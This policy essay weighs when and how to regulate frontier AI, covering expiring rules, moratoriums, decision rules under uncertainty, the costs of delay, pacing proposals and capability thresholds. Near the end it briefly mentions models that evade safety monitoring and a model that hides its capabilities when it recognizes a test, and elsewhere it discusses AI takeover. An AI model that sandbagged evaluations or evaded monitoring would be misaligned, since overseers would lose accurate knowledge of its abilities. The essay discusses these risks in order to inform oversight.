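Expiry dates can change what companies do while a rule is in force. Suppose a company could make a product comply with an AI rule for $10 million and would then earn $3 million a year from it. If the rule were permanent, the company would recover its money in a little over three years. If the rule ends after two years, the company does better to withhold the product until then. Customers go without it for two years, and nobody builds the safer version.

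Expiry dates are a poor fit for rules that require expensive redesigns, because companies can't recover the money when the law ends. They work better for duties such as reporting accidents, which cost less to start and are easy to stop. But people most want to be able to undo the rules with the largest sunk costs.

Each renewal date also gives people a chance to end a law by preventing a vote, even if they don't object to the law itself. In 2017 Texas legislators failed to renew the state medical board during a fight over unrelated bills, and the governor had to call a special session to save it. An AI safety law with a renewal date would give companies that dislike it, or a senator with another grievance, the same opportunity.

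To reduce the risk of a temporary AI law expiring by accident, lawmakers can set its expiry date away from budget deadlines and require an independent evaluation well before that date. They could also have the law extend automatically for a few months if the legislature hasn't voted on renewal. They should allow only one automatic extension, because repeated extensions would make the law effectively permanent.

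A scheduled review does not help if serious harm happens first. If a government had adopted an AI rule with a five-year review when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, the review would not be due until August 2030. Officials could instead reconsider the rule whenever testing showed that a model had a specified dangerous capability. But even a prompt review cannot undo what the rule has already allowed. If the rule had let a developer publish the weights of a dangerous model, tightening it would not recall them.

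### Temporary bans on regulating

A government can also put a time limit on a ban against regulation. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing many state AI laws, as part of a budget bill. Senators tried to require states to accept a moratorium to qualify for some federal broadband money, and negotiators briefly considered a five-year version. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. An attempt to include a similar provision in that year's defense bill also failed.

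Supporters of pausing state AI rules had a reasonable argument about sunk costs. If 50 states adopt different rules, a small developer may spend heavily to comply with all of them, and it can't recover that money when Congress later replaces them with one national rule. A short pause while Congress writes that rule could avoid the waste.

But a moratorium on state laws has lasting drawbacks too. States could regulate again when it ended, but they would have lost years in which they could have tried different rules and hired people to enforce them. Companies would have built products and businesses on the assumption that states couldn't interfere, and would have good reason to lobby for an extension. Harm to residents in the meantime might be permanent.

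Ten years is also a very long time in AI, about eight times as long as OpenAI took to go from GPT-5 to GPT-6.2 Astra. A moratorium without national rules to replace state ones would produce little evidence about which rules work, so Congress might know little more about regulating AI at the end than at the beginning.

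## How should the two sides be weighed against each other?

Expiry dates and trials can make an AI rule easier to undo, but a government still has to decide whether to adopt the rule. A short calculation shows which facts matter most to that decision.

### An example with invented numbers

Let p be the chance that the danger is real. Regulating now loses, on average,

c + (1 − p) × qR × L,

where c is the cost of the early delay, qR is the chance that a needless rule sticks, and L is the lasting loss if it does. Waiting loses

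p × qD × H,

where H is the harm and qD is the chance that the harm is past undoing before the government acts. The example assumes that early regulation prevents the harm. All the numbers are invented.

Suppose p is 0.1, qD is 0.5, H is 100, c is 2, qR is 0.5 and L is 10. The expected loss is then 2 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 10 = 6.5 from regulating and 0.1 × 0.5 × 100 = 5 from waiting, so waiting is slightly better. The table shows how the result changes with some of these numbers.

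| Assumptions | Regulating loses | Waiting loses | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 6.5 | 5 | Wait |
| The rule expires reliably (qR = 0.1) | 2.9 | 5 | Regulate |
| Better oversight (qD = 0.2) | 6.5 | 2 | Wait |
| Both improvements | 2.9 | 2 | Wait |
| Original numbers, but H = 1,000 | 6.5 | 50 | Regulate |
| Both improvements and H = 1,000 | 2.9 | 20 | Regulate |

When the harm is 100, the choice between regulating and waiting depends on how reversible each is. Better oversight makes waiting safer, while a rule that expires reliably is worth adopting early. But legislatures renew temporary laws so often that a government can't simply assume a low qR, the chance that the rule becomes permanent.

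When the harm is 1,000, it outweighs everything else. Regulating would lose only 11 even if a needless rule were certain to last forever. Better oversight still helps a great deal, but it would have to reduce qD to 6.5% to make waiting as good as regulating.

More generally, regulating is better when p is greater than

(c + qR × L) ÷ (qD × H + qR × L).

This threshold is 12.7% with the original numbers and 1.4% when H is 1,000. But L can dominate just as easily. If L, the loss from a needless rule that stuck, were also 1,000, the threshold would rise to about 50%, and reducing qR to 0.1 would then lower it to 17%. Being able to undo a rule therefore matters a lot when the worst cases on both sides are enormous.

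The example favors early regulation by assuming that it works. With H at 1,000, a less effective rule would still be worth adopting if it prevented more than 13% of the expected harm. With H at 100, the original rule isn't worth adopting even if it works perfectly. A rule that drove development to less careful countries could add to the harm. The example also favors waiting in one respect, because it assumes that a government that acts late but still in time loses nothing by regulating.

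The example also treats p as fixed. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk depends on how carefully developers train and test their models, and on whether they hold back a model when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a set chance of disaster. If he is right, a rule that made developers more careful could reduce p while people went on using AI, which would be better than either choice in the table.

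### What if nobody agrees on the probabilities?

The expected-value calculation needs a probability for the danger, and critics object that nobody knows how likely an AI catastrophe is. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, replies that policymakers can't avoid judging how likely one is. People who say it is impossible to put a number on the risk of a terrorist attack on the New York subway still take the train to work, which they wouldn't do if they thought an attack was likely. A regulator who does nothing about AI has made a similar judgment.

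Sunstein responds to this kind of argument by saying that choices reveal what people believe, which may have little to do with how likely an event is. He points out that his two Labradors also make choices about traffic and strangers, and nobody would base policy on the probabilities those choices imply. That seems right, but the regulator still has to choose.

Expected value is a poor guide when a tiny probability is multiplied by a huge loss. Suppose H were a million in the example. If the danger had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being real, the expected loss from waiting would be 50, and regulating would clearly be better. If the chance were one in a million, the expected loss from waiting would be only 0.5. No expert can tell these two probabilities apart, so Phillips-Robins wants agencies to justify such decisions in words as well as numbers.

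A government may not need an exact probability. When H is 1,000 and L is 10, regulating is better if the chance of irreversible harm, p × qD, is above about 0.7%. The estimates Gan collected of the chance of AI catastrophe run from 5% to 75%, so people who disagree widely about the risk could still agree on the rule if they agreed on L, but many of them disagree about L too.

Other decision rules need no probabilities. Under maximin, the decision-maker picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Under minimax regret, the decision-maker works out how much worse each option is than the best one available, for each way the world might turn out. This difference is the regret, and the decision-maker picks the option with the smallest maximum regret. The table applies all three rules to the example, with p at 0.1 and the other numbers unchanged. The figures in brackets are the losses or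 regrets from regulating and from waiting, in that order.

| Size of the permanent losses | Expected value | Maximin | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| H = 100, L = 10 | Wait (6.5, 5) | Regulate (12, 100) | Regulate (12, 98) |
| H = 1,000, L = 10 | Regulate (6.5, 50) | Regulate (12, 1,000) | Regulate (12, 998) |
| H = 1,000, L = 1,000 | Wait (452, 50) | Wait (1,002, 1,000) | Wait (1,002, 998) |

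Maximin would favor regulating in the first row even if the danger had a one-in-a-billion chance of being real. A society that followed it everywhere could spend all its money on a few conceivable catastrophes and have none left for smaller but nearly certain disasters. Sunstein thinks maximin makes most sense when one option's worst outcome is much worse than the other's, the possible gains from the two are not hugely different, and avoiding the worst outcome doesn't itself involve extremely large losses.

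AI policy often fails the last two conditions, since eliminating AI's worst cases could mean giving up extraordinary gains in health and income. Sunstein still considers strong precautions reasonable when a catastrophe is possible, its probability is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. A testing requirement could meet his conditions for maximin more easily than a halt, because it gives up much less.

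Maximin gives little or no guidance when both worst cases are permanent and equally bad. In the table's last row, a government following it would wait only because the initial delay adds 2 to the loss from regulating. If extinction were possible either way, from uncontrolled AI or from a pandemic that AI could have stopped, the rule would give no reason to prefer either choice.

Minimax regret breaks down in the same way. An option that nobody would choose can also change its result, a flaw that could matter in politics. Suppose a government considers these losses.

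| Option | Loss if AI is dangerous | Loss if AI is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 70 | 0 |
| License developers | 20 | 60 |
| Halt development | 0 | 90 |

If the only options are waiting and licensing, the maximum regret is 50 for waiting and 60 for licensing, so the government waits. Adding a halt as a third option raises the maximum regret for waiting to 70 but leaves licensing at 60, so the government switches to licensing, even though the halt itself has the largest maximum regret (90). A government's choice between waiting and licensing shouldn't depend on whether a halt is also an option.

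Every rule that ignores probabilities fails when both worst cases are permanent, so a government in that position has to ask how likely each one is and whether they are equally bad.

### Is extinction different from other permanent losses?

Many supporters of precaution argue that too much regulation is easier to correct than too little. A society that has restrained AI too much can change its mind, but nobody can correct anything after human extinction or a permanent loss of control to AI systems. Extinction also prevents every later generation from existing. Phillips-Robins finds it at least plausible that this loss makes extinction far worse than a disaster that kills most people but leaves survivors who could recover.

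One objection is that restraint could be permanent too. In earlier work, the philosopher Nick Bostrom counted permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe, alongside extinction. A world that never developed advanced AI might be poorer than it could have been, and would remain exposed to other dangers such as engineered pandemics.

Extinction has to happen only once, while stagnation lasts only if every later generation keeps up the restraint. Even the longest-lasting restrictions on earlier technologies have so far lasted decades, and officials have begun to relax several of them. This argument is persuasive for a national rule, because people could see from other countries' progress what they were missing. It is less persuasive for a worldwide ban, because no country would be left to show what AI could have done, and the institutions enforcing the ban might be powerful enough to resist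 repeal. The difference between the two risks therefore shrinks as restraint becomes more global and better enforced.

### Deaths during a delay

A harder objection to waiting is that people die in the meantime. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have a dangerous operation. About 170,000 people die every day. If superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) could cure disease and aging, postponing it would deny many of them the chance of a much longer life.

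Bostrom's simplest model considers only people alive today and offers them two options: launching superintelligence now or never. Without it, they can expect to live another 40 years on average. With it, he assumes that everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases the average remaining lifespan when

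(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom then adds to his model the option of waiting while safety research reduces the risk. Unless the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow, the best delay is at most a few years. Very fast safety progress favors an earlier launch because the risk soon becomes small, and so does very slow progress, because waiting achieves little. In many versions of the model, the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then pause briefly before using it widely, since researchers can learn most about its safety once they have the system itself to study.

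Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls Bostrom's paper an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent". The criticism has some force, but Bostrom does recommend a pause, and his own arithmetic supports restraint more than the 97% figure suggests. At the death rate he assumes, each person has about a 2.5% chance of dying before the launch if it is delayed by a year. If the launch risk is 20%, a year's delay is worth it if safety work reduces the risk to below about 18%. The AI Futures Project hopes to reduce the risk of an AI takeover from 75% to around 40%. If a takeover killed everyone, that reduction would justify a delay of about 35 years in Bostrom's basic model, which doesn't discount the future.

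The calculation also depends on counting only people alive now. Bostrom presents this as one perspective among several and leaves future generations for later analysis. He notes that his 2003 work showed very long delays can in theory be worthwhile for humanity as a whole if they make extinction less likely.

Average lifespans can also be a poor guide to what people want. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once. When he accounts for this caution, the best delays get somewhat longer. Old, sick or poor people have more reason to want an early launch than young and comfortable people, so no single date is best for everyone. A critic in the online discussion *Optimal timing for superintelligence* expects people to quote Bostrom's calculation in support of acceleration even though it assumes away most of the moral and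 practical problems.

A pause on the most powerful systems need not stop all medical progress. Bostrom accepts that if narrower AI tools led to effective treatments for aging, people could reasonably wait much longer for superintelligence. A government that restrains frontier AI therefore has good reason to exempt medical tools that don't add to the danger.

### Growth during a delay

The economist Charles Jones considered forgone growth in *The AI Dilemma* (2024). In his simplest model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction each year. A planner decides how many years to run it before shutting it down for good. The planner should stop when the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, reaches

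g ÷ δ,

where g is the growth rate and δ is the yearly risk. Here that is 10, and Jones starts from a value of about six for the United States.

As people get richer, each year of life becomes more valuable compared with further consumption. How quickly this happens depends on how fast the gains from extra income shrink. If every doubling of income improves well-being by the same amount, the planner should run AI for 40 years and accept a total extinction risk of about one in three. Under another common assumption, that the gains shrink faster, the planner should stop after about four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4%. As Bostrom notes, the planner tolerates much more risk if AI also reduces death rates.

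Jones's results show that forgone growth can't settle the question without judging how much extra income is worth to people who are already rich. Jones also compares using AI with giving it up permanently, whereas a pause only delays it. A country that pauses for two years and then grows as fast as it would have anyway stays two years behind its earlier path. This loss is lasting, especially for poor people who live through those years, but far smaller than the loss from never using AI.

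Whoever makes the decision may also accept more risk than others would. In the forum post *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, an AI risk of a few percent can easily be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole. But it is rational for people who care only about their own survival to accept even more, since they will die anyway if they wait too long. The post warns that sharing safety techniques might fail to reduce the total risk, because it could encourage such people to launch earlier. This is an argument for letting a public body set the acceptable risk, provided it gives some weight to future generations.

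### What do current proposals assume?

Current proposals for AI policy disagree about facts as well as values. The table gives the main factual belief behind each approach.

| Approach | Main factual belief |
|---|---|
| Light rules and strong state capacity | Officials will recognize a danger and act before the harm is permanent |
| Tools for international pacing | Countries can verify how fast others are developing AI |
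| Domestic pacing | Extra time will make AI much safer before a rival catches up |
| Existing general law | Courts can remedy most harms after they happen |
| A worldwide halt | Superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, and states can enforce a ban |

Winter and Bullock want governments to prepare to regulate without yet imposing strict rules. They recommend reporting requirements, whistleblower protections, tests before release, better security for model weights, and legal definitions that officials can update quickly. Taxpayers would pay most of the cost, and the burden on companies would be negligible. In the invented example, these measures would reduce qD while keeping c and L small.

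That combination is attractive and makes sense under a wide range of views about the danger. But officials might not act on the information they have. They might recognize a dangerous model and still hesitate until a developer had published its weights. Winter and Bullock also go too far when they argue that almost anything that even slightly improves the odds of a good transition is worth its drawbacks. Taken literally, that argument would justify the strict early rules they oppose.

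The July 2026 open letter *Pacing the Frontier* has over 1,000 signatures from employees of frontier AI companies. According to the AI Futures Project, it asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The proposal resembles Posner's argument for buying an option, because countries could start developing ways to check one another's data centers now and decide later whether to slow down. The option is worth little if the checks don't work or other countries refuse them.

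In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called for slowing capabilities themselves. He argued that forgoing AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, explains that the principles for legislation in Amodei's November essay include a speed limit meant to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. A leading company could benefit from limits that keep competitors behind it, so lawmakers should judge the proposal on its merits. But Anthropic has also held itself back. In late November, it delayed the initial training of its next model by six weeks.

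The AI Futures Project offers four options for domestic pacing, roughly in order of difficulty:

- The government temporarily stops companies from improving their frontier models, including internal ones.
- Companies must devote minimum shares of their computing power to serving customers (perhaps 70%) and to safety research that they publish (perhaps 25%).
- Companies may use only older models for AI research, such as those that finished training at least nine months earlier.
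- Companies must keep the risk of existential catastrophe below a limit, such as 1% a month, as judged by outside assessors.

The group recommends choosing either the second or the third option, but not both. It considers the risk limit best in theory, because companies could go faster whenever they could show it was safe. But this option depends most on disputed probabilities, and the group admits that a hostile government could use the assessors' judgments to punish a company it disliked. The group also points out that 1% a month is an enormous risk to permit, given that American aviation rules allow at most a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

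Its members are confident that strict pacing would be good once AI can fully automate software engineering, which their median forecasts put between 2027 and 2030. They disagree about starting strict pacing now: some think it would clearly help, while others consider it neutral or only slightly good. All of them favor starting a moderate trial now, so that regulators can learn how to pace AI before they have to do it strictly.

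The legal scholar Gregory Dickinson sees more danger in hurried lawmaking than in waiting. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) argues that people have responded to new technologies, from the printing press to the elevator, with wonder, then fear, then legislation. Laws written for a particular technology may lock in its early designs, protect established companies and go out of date faster than agencies can revise them. Dickinson would rely mainly on existing law about fraud, contracts and compensation for harm, which courts can apply to new cases, and would keep new laws rare, modest and general.

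This approach keeps qR low and suits many AI disputes, such as those over false statements by a chatbot or a badly designed product. It works much less well for harm that no court can repair. A company can't compensate the victims of a pandemic that kills millions, and nobody could sue after people permanently lost control of AI. The threat of a lawsuit would deter a company only if it expected to survive and thought it might have to pay.

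At the other extreme, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a worldwide halt in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They want a treaty that bans advanced AI, the computing infrastructure that supports it and research into better AI algorithms. The treaty would have no end date, although Bostrom notes that they seem to favor building superintelligence after a very long delay.

Someone who is almost certain of disaster has a strong case for a halt, because the technology given up is unlikely to have been safe. Someone who puts the risk at 5% may still want strict precautions, but has to take the permanent losses from a halt much more seriously. A halt also depends on international agreement. According to the summary *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, the philosopher Toby Ord thinks the United States and China might eventually agree not to build superintelligence, because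 people will see the danger in existing systems as AI improves. That evidence might come too late if AI's abilities jump suddenly.

### What should trigger stricter rules?

Whatever approach a government chooses, it needs a way to decide which models the rules cover and when to tighten them. Many proposals use the amount of computation used to train a model. In December 2026, Anthropic published evidence that this is a poor guide to capability. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. California's law on frontier models sets its threshold at that number, so it would miss those models.

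The most capable Claude models may still have exceeded the threshold, as one commenter noted in the online discussion *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). But any fixed threshold becomes less useful over time, because developers need less computation each year to match a given capability. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the computation needed falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. At that rate, a dangerous ability that takes 10^26 operations this year would take about 2 × 10^24 to 6 × 10^24 next year, below the EU's threshold of 10^25. Under an older estimate of a threefold reduction each year, it would take about two years to reach the threshold.

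This matters even more for international agreements. Inspectors can look for huge data centers, but if a much smaller one is enough to train a dangerous model, a country could do it without anyone noticing.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested another measure in November. Companies would agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts text before developers train it further to solve problems and act as an assistant. The companies would not cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea of shared measures but objected to relying on loss alone, because it doesn't reflect the later training.

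Faisal gives Kaplan's main example, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, about 0.90, but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's version of a general capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, about 0.88, but scored only 137. A limit between these two loss levels would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

Kaplan would combine a capability score with measurements of how easily models get around safety monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. Auditors inside the companies would check the results. These measures reflect the actual danger more directly, but a model that recognizes a test might hide what it can do. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by briefly training the model on the tested tasks.

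Regulators could still use computing power in another way, by checking how a company divides it among activities. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give an example in which pacing reduces the share spent on improving capabilities from 66% to 20%. They concede that their basic accounting method would not withstand determined cheating, but argue that stronger audits could limit the error to about 6%.

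Suddenly lifting almost any such limit could cause a jump in capabilities. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that companies may keep discovering better methods while a limit prevents them from using those methods. A rule that ends abruptly on a fixed date could therefore cause such a jump. The three still support limits on loss, because the time gained may outweigh the harm from the later acceleration. But a government that wants its AI limits to be reversible should plan to loosen them in stages, testing the models after each one.
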